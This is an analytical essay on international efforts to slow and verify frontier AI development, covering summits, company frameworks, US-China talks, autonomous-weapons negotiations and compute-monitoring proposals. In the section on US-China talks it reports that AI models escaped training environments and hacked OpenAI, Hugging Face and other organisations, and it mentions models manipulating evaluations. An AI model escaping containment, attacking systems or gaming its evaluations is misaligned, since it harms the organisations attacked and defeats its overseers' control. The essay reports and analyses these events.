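On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate stop, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

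In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) summarises Amodei's proposal as action inside the leading companies, among companies and governments, and eventually worldwide, including China.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation for frontier developers. They would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

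David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets regulation to serve its interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because big companies can absorb fixed costs that would badly hurt small ones. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25 per cent of its revenue on them, and one with $500 million would spend 10 per cent.

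But the proposed rules cover frontier developers, most of which are large. The waiting period would also hold back the company with the strongest model the most, so a leading company that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to request it. The charge fits Amodei's policy on China better. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the September essay urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Whatever their value for safety, those restrictions handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

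Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks AI companies' warnings have become harder to dismiss as self-interest. She cites, among other reasons, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and left with a warning about self-improving AI. Giving up a job is better evidence of sincerity than writing an essay, but it is evidence about only one employee. A company can also believe in a danger while profiting from the remedy, as DuPont may have done with CFCs.

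### What six weeks bought

Anthropic has done a little of what it recommends. In the November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Smaller-scale research continues.

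The AI Futures Project modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about 5 to 7 per cent of the pretraining time the company gives up, which is at least 42 days.

A long delay at one company can achieve very little. In a simple example with invented dates, companies A, B and C are due to reach a dangerous capability on days 300, 303 and 330.

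| Who delays by 42 days | A arrives | B arrives | C arrives | Time the world gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 300 | Day 303 | Day 330 | None |
| Only A | Day 342 | Day 303 | Day 330 | 3 days |
| All three | Day 342 | Day 345 | Day 372 | 42 days |

If A delays alone, it falls from first place to last and the world gains three days. If all three delay, the world gains 14 times as much time and A keeps its place. A company therefore has good reason to ask for a rule that binds its competitors, whether it sincerely fears the technology or merely wants to stay in front.

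A company also risks little by calling for binding rules while the government opposes them, because it can keep racing and blame the absence of a law. Anthropic's delay is more convincing than its essays because the company gave something up by delaying, although it is hard to judge from outside how much. Some of the security work might have been necessary anyway, and a company that expects to train better after six weeks of preparation loses less than six weeks.

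The example has the same weakness as a national law. If C is Chinese, an American rule would delay only A and B, to days 342 and 345, and C would arrive first, on day 330. The world would gain 30 days, but the United States would lose to China in the race it most wants to win.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

The Trump administration's stated aim is to stay ahead in AI. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opposed regulating AI on the grounds that regulation would keep the United States from becoming the dominant force. Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and in September 2026 he claimed that the United States led China "and all others".

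China's government presents itself as the side that wants cooperation. Its foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that global pacing would require China's cooperation, but he had also called for keeping China short of chips, so Beijing was unlikely to welcome the proposal. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, took a warmer tone at a defence conference in Beijing that week, describing a growing need for China and the United States to cooperate on AI.

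The dispute between the United States and China over open AI models follows commercial interests. Most leading American models are closed, so customers can use them but cannot download their weights. Chinese companies seek wide adoption by releasing cheaper models that anyone can download, and American businesses have begun to use them. The United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, while China accuses the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has concluded that America needs more open models of its own to compete.

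The American and Chinese governments would each find it convenient to limit what the other does best. A ban on releasing powerful open models would take away China's main route to foreign users while leaving American companies free to sell access. A ceiling on computing power would constrain the United States more, because it has far more of it. Europe and America had a similar dispute over whether the ozone treaty should limit production or consumption, and they settled it by limiting both. An AI agreement might need a similar compromise, though open releases are harder to bargain over because a government cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

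Wagman suggests that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that would lead both to slow or pause specified kinds of AI development, instead of negotiating a limit on its speed now. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations. The idea is attractive because neither government has to give up anything today. But it postpones the argument until the signs appear, when whichever government is ahead would have a strong reason to dispute them.

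### Countries without a frontier laboratory

Most other governments' immediate interest is access to AI. The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one sponsored by the United States and the other by China, and both supported helping developing countries use and build AI. A poor country that hopes AI will make up for a shortage of doctors or teachers has little reason to welcome a limit that leaves the best systems with the countries that already own them.

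Open models are particularly valuable to such a country because it can run them without anyone's permission. The American order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models overnight, made that advantage clearer. If an agreement restricted open releases, these governments would probably ask for something in return, as developing countries did when they gave up CFCs. Guaranteed access to closed models might be enough, but only if they trusted Washington or Beijing not to withdraw it in the next dispute.

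Countries that cannot build superintelligence cannot gain by winning the race, but a catastrophe would harm them as much as the country that caused it, so they should favour limits on the most advanced systems more than the leading countries do. This reasoning does not extend to limits on ordinary models. Access and restraint would conflict less if an agreement treated the most advanced systems separately from ordinary models.

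### From opinion to policy

In Jain's survey, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. Politicians lose little by ignoring a view that people hold but do not vote on, and an industry that cares intensely about the same question can easily outweigh these voters.

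Voters also have no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. About eight in ten considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Trump nevertheless bases AI policy on competition with China, so majorities of this size evidently do not decide policy by themselves.

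Public views on AI could matter more after an accident, when voters pay attention and politicians look for something popular to do. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue. The polls suggest that required testing would then pass more easily than a ban, because most people choose testing when offered both.

Official positions need a different kind of caution, because governments announce them partly to bargain. A government willing to accept limits may deny it to win concessions, and an unwilling one may call for talks to make its rival look unreasonable. Governments also back away from their own demands, as the United States did in the 1980s over missile inspections at any time and place. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought before the September 2026 summit that a formal agreement might be nearly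 impossible, and that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. Such an acknowledgment would be easy to make, so it would reveal little about what either would give up.

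## The record of AI diplomacy since 2023

Governments first jointly acknowledged the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised little beyond further talks. Governments have since held three more summits, created two UN bodies and opened a treaty for signature, and the United States and China have begun talks with each other. No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

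### Four summits

| Summit | What participants signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Declaration on AI risks: 28 countries and the EU | China took no part in a side agreement on government testing of models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU. Safety commitments: 16 companies, later 20 | China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement |
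| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 signatories, including China | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on sharing AI's benefits: nearly 90 countries and organisations | None of the leading AI powers |

None of these texts is legally binding. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the subject widened from catastrophic risk to jobs, energy and access to AI. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since governments sign more readily when a text requires less of them. But the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, which required almost nothing. Vice-President JD Vance warned the Paris audience against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not address hard questions about national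 security.

A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions were compatible because the declaration did not establish any global governance.

The ministers at Seoul made one promise that outsiders could check, which was to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. A threshold is a level of capability at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and no government faced consequences for the omission.

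The summits achieved more in research. At Bletchley, the British government commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain and the United States set up institutes that test frontier models. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, but the institutes continued testing.

### Twenty companies and their frameworks

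The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each framework would set thresholds for severe risk and explain what the company would do as a model approached them. If safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. This is the closest any summit came to restraint, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

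By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so at most nine resulted from the commitments.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. The frameworks generally did not quantify the risk a company would accept or name the capabilities at which it would pause development.

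These scores are based on a stricter standard than the one the companies accepted in Seoul, so a company with a score of 10 per cent may still have kept its promise to publish a plan. They also measure only what the plans say, and a company with a score of 35 per cent may not follow its own.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) came closer to measuring conduct. It scored 16 companies on what they had publicly done to honour earlier pledges to the Biden administration. The average score was just over half, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, since the details could help attackers.

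Companies have also loosened their own frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on its own, arguing that pausing would not help if competitors kept going. Anthropic's later six-week delay had little effect, which suggests the argument has some force. But it also makes an unconditional promise conditional, so somebody has to establish whether a rival has defected, and the Seoul commitments did not assign that task to anyone.

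### What the new institutions may do

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and publish a yearly summary of the evidence. They may inform policy but not prescribe it, and their remit excludes military AI. When the Assembly voted on the members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others exchange views. The Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

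The ozone treaty's experts showed that a scientific panel can matter a great deal by telling governments which deadlines were feasible. Those governments had already agreed on limits and on a procedure for tightening them, whereas the AI panel has no such limits to advise on.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has produced the only binding treaty devoted to AI. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The convention requires parties to make sure that AI is used in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider whether any uses should be put under a moratorium or banned, though each decides for itself.

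The convention's exemptions cover most of what an agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research on systems that are not yet in use is mostly exempt too. For private companies, a government can apply the convention's rules or take other measures. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it had not reached that number at the start of 2026. Once it is in force, parties will have to report to one another on what they have done, but they will face no penalty for doing little.

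China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The organisation would find it awkward to ask its members to accept limits because it recruits them by promising access.

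None of these bodies has the power to inspect a laboratory, block a training run or punish a state that lets its companies race. On 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for something closer to such powers. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. The day before Amodei spoke, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

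### Washington and Beijing in September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting.

The two governments returned to the subject after a series of AI accidents that summer. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped from their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi-K3 also acted outside the limits of their tests. Because the accidents involved models from both countries, neither government could treat the problem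 as the other's alone.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York in the week of 21 September 2026. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although it was only the first of Trump's second term.

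Xi visited the White House on 24 September. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The headline of *‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, described Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

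The official accounts differed less than the speeches. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two leaders agreed to create the channel. The White House added that they would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, summarises China's account, which was that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Under either account, the channel might not place any limits on AI.

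Such a channel could still be valuable. If a Chinese company's model escaped and broke into an American power grid, the US government might mistake the accident for an attack, and a prompt warning would benefit both sides. The 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents were similar in this respect, and governments accepted them quickly because they gave up little by doing so. Reporting is harder when nobody else has noticed the incident. A government would have to tell its main rival that a leading laboratory had lost control of a model, and perhaps reveal what the model could do.

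### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi held their third summit of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without settling on a specific definition and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports only that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, without offering details. China's account repeated that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The American rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect on the day of the summit.

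The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The public record is therefore one American official's description in a television interview and a general Chinese phrase that does not contradict it.

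Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Bessent's wording is ambiguous. The first part covers any military decision and the second only major actions, so it is unclear whether a drone could choose which truck to hit. "Involved" could mean approving each strike or just switching the system on. The promise applies to weapons in service now if "superintelligence" means all AI, as the White House uses the term, but to nothing either army has if it means systems far beyond human ability.

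It may also have changed very little for the United States, because a defence directive dating from 2012 already required commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in writing and understood which decision it covered.

### A week under the consensus rule

While Trump and Xi were discussing human control, 128 states were debating in Geneva whether to make it a legal duty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework to which parties add protocols on particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's parties have held expert meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014 and decided in 2016 to set up a formal group. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate, by consensus,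 "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

The group adopted those elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. Under the elements, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report based on the conference documents, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command and limit their targets, duration and area of operation. People should be able to shut the weapons down where feasible, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But the experts could not agree on any prohibitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to ban weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that target people.

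Support for going further was broad, though the counts measure different things. By September, more than 70 states accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)). On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the General Assembly, which decides by majority, to urge the convention's parties to start negotiating. Nine abstained, including China, and only the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 sympathetic states.

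The United States argued for a non-binding document because states could apply it immediately, without ratification, and revise it as the technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, as Jurist reports. Most other governments replied that the people who wrote the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind.

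Four timetables were on offer or emerged during the week:

| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair (Peru) | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

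Before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and the conference never adopted one.

Løvold also tracked how the mandate shrank. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around every operative part of the chair's proposal to mark it as disputed. On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night this became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russia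 objected, the draft no longer contained that phrase and said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate".

The supporters of a treaty made nearly all the concessions because they needed an agreement and Russia did not. If the conference had failed, the experts' mandate would have ended and autonomous weapons would have stayed as lightly regulated as they were. A government that prefers the existing situation can wait for the others to give up whatever it dislikes, and it hardly matters how many others there are.

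The rule is hard to satisfy. If each of 128 parties independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, it would pass only 28 per cent of the time (0.99¹²⁸). In practice objections are not independent, since small states seldom hold out alone against a large majority, while Russia could do so with few consequences.

A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia could have protected itself without a veto by staying out. By blocking negotiations, Russia kept other states from writing a standard that critics could cite against it and from using a forum whose members include most military powers.

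There is a serious argument for the consensus rule. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons would be effective only if the states with the advanced technology took part, and that this required consensus. Japan's neighbours include Russia, China and North Korea, and a treaty without them would restrict Japan without reducing the threat they pose. Consensus gives those powers a reason to keep negotiating, though in Geneva it also let one of them strip the text of its substance.

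### What could follow by 2028

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). This description has some merit, because the experts will now draft an instrument instead of a list of elements. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026).

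The experts meet for a week in March 2027 and another in late August. In 2028 they must report to the parties and recommend whether to adopt the result as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block it. Unless both countries change their positions, the most likely results are a non-binding text or another extension.

Supporters of a treaty could also move to another forum, as the Oslo group did for cluster munitions. The General Assembly is another option because it can adopt a treaty by vote. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban in a Geneva forum that worked by consensus, and Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. The Assembly adopted it within days by 154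 votes to 3.

The Arms Trade Treaty required ratification by any 50 states and entered into force the year after it was adopted. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, some of which have still not ratified it, so it is not in force. A majority that adopts a text despite a veto can therefore also bring the treaty into force by requiring a modest number of ratifications from any states, but it cannot make Russia or the United States join.

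### Five tests

AI diplomacy does well on agreement, the first of the five tests, since governments have settled on a text at nearly every meeting. Participation is high for texts that require little. It is uneven for the Seoul commitments, which covered most leading American developers but only a few Chinese ones.

It is hard to tell whether most of the promises have been kept because they are too vague. The two clearest exceptions are the ministers' promise of shared risk thresholds, which they did not keep, and the companies' promise to publish frameworks, which 12 of the 20 had kept by late 2025. Compliance with the Shenzhen understanding cannot be assessed until someone defines what counts as a major military action.

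The AI summits have continued through changes of government in Britain and the United States, and Switzerland plans to host the next one in 2027. But the concern with catastrophic risk faded from the declarations within 15 months, and two leading companies rewrote their frameworks when competition grew.

Effectiveness is the weakest part of this record. No government or company is known to have held back a model because of an international commitment. The 2024 Seoul summit may have led up to nine companies to write safety frameworks, and California and New York now require large developers to publish such frameworks. Legislators might have thought of this requirement anyway, since three companies had frameworks before the summit.

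### Early steps or a way to avoid limits

Optimists can point to the ozone negotiations, in which a 1985 convention that set no limits led to binding cuts 30 months later. They can argue that the AI summits have produced the scientific reports, testing institutes and personal contacts that a later agreement would need, and that two rivals could learn to exchange awkward information through the incident channel.

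The pessimistic reading is that talks relieve governments of pressure to do anything else. For ten years, ministers asked about killer robots have been able to mention a group of experts in Geneva. Løvold quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who called the November outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

A weak first declaration does not show whether governments sincerely want limits, because sincere and insincere efforts are both likely to begin with one. If nine in ten efforts of each kind begin with a vague declaration, seeing one should not change anyone's mind. The useful evidence is behaviour that would be easy for a government that wanted limits and hard for one that did not.

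The ozone talks had such evidence by 1985. The United States had already banned most CFC aerosols at home and was pressing other countries to follow. The governments that agreed the 1985 convention also scheduled negotiations on a protocol for 1987, and met that date. The leading country in AI, by contrast, has rejected global governance in front of the General Assembly. The experts on autonomous weapons have a deadline for a report but not for a treaty, and the pessimistic reading fits the record on those weapons better so far. The US–China channel is only ten weeks old, so it is too new to judge.

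That assessment could change if a government used the channel to report an accident at one of its own companies before journalists found out. It could also change if Washington and Beijing published a joint text on military AI that ruled out a weapon one of them planned to buy, or if a company withheld a finished model because it had crossed a published threshold, and lost sales to a rival as a result.

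The weapons experts' meeting on 1 March 2027 will provide the next evidence. If Russia or the United States lets them draft even one prohibition, the mandate will have achieved something that three years of work on the elements did not. If either refuses to discuss prohibitions at all, the states that want a treaty will have little reason to wait for the 2028 report.

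## Engineering studies: checking and enforcing an AI agreement

Unlike the AI agreements reached since 2023, an agreement that limited what anyone may build would need a way to check compliance. Engineers had been working on tools for this for several years before the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for them. Most proposals start from compute.

### Why compute

Governments would ideally limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The computation used in training is easier to define and measure, and it requires thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make.

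*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants.

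Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research would still leave roughly a million chips without a known owner.

Outsiders can recognise a large data centre by its cooling equipment and electricity use, but these signs fade as the site gets smaller:

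| H100 chips at the site | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large, and hard to conceal | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

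The last column assumes that the chips run at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁴ operations for training any model. A site of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites find reliably, could reach that limit in little more than a day. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government could hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could then rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Enforcing a limit this low therefore requires inspectors to account for the chips themselves.

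### Why a limit loses force

As Barnett's estimates implied, better training methods soon weaken a fixed limit on computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a dangerous capability that took 10²⁶ operations today, 100 times the proposed limit, would fall within the limit in 4.2 years. At 60-fold a year, the top of the range Barnett collected, it would take 13 months.

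Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to find smaller sites. After three years of threefold annual gains in efficiency, 370 chips could do what 10,000 did before, and satellites would probably miss them. Chips that do the same work with less electricity make sites even harder to find, as do methods for training one model across several sites. If these trends continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

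### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

The four researchers who wrote the draft work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. They would stop AI from becoming more capable, for decades if necessary, while letting people go on using existing models. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
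|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and need permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ to retrain a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues considered close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Regulators could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

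Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the ceiling. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory, and plants that they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

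The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because such advances would make the ceiling less effective. The ban also covers the design of more efficient AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, but they concede that inspectors could miss a few people working on a different approach to AI.

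A council of the United States and China would run the agreement, and a technical body would handle the details. The technical body's director could tighten a limit immediately for 30 days, but either country could then veto the change. Other countries could join the agreement, though the two founders would decide whether to admit them to the council. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

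If one country suspected a secret site in another, it could request an inspection on 24 hours' notice. A serious weakness of the draft is that the council has to approve each of these inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, does not let the accused state refuse an inspection. Permanent inspectors at declared sites and each side's own intelligence would make up for some of this, but the permanent inspectors would not see a secret site.

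Under the draft, violators would first face closer monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions. If these failed, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the violator's project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Countries outside the agreement would face the same threat, and members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making machines, though these countries could still rent monitored chips abroad. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

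Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign the agreement, so they propose reaching it in stages. They also list its drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI and of the benefits that better AI would have brought.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not do much to speed up AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption may be out of date. By July 2026, employees across the industry wanted a way to slow down automated AI development. An agreement signed now would probably also have to check what finished models are doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder.

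### Plan A

The AI Futures Project accepts more risk in exchange for more progress. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "We're not exactly de-growthers", and the outlet describes the plan's pause as temporary.

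Scher and colleagues propose banning research into better AI methods, while the AI Futures Project proposes making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Publication would make it harder to build a secret lead, but a hidden project could also use everything the others published.

The draft agreement and Plan A also differ in how much hidden compute they can tolerate. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about Plan A, puts about 99 per cent of AI compute in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 per cent would be about 200,000 chips. If one government gathered a tenth of those, or 20,000 chips, it could pass the draft agreement's ceiling in 14 hours. Under Plan A, the same chips would matter less once development resumed, because the secret project would have to keep up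 with open projects that had far more. That would not hold during the pause itself, when the open projects would be stopped.

If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since signing. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". To make it possible, each side might hold a switch that disables the other's chips, or both might build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. According to the interview summary, monitoring equipment would cost an estimated few billion dollars at first and then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did.

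### Checking what the chips are doing

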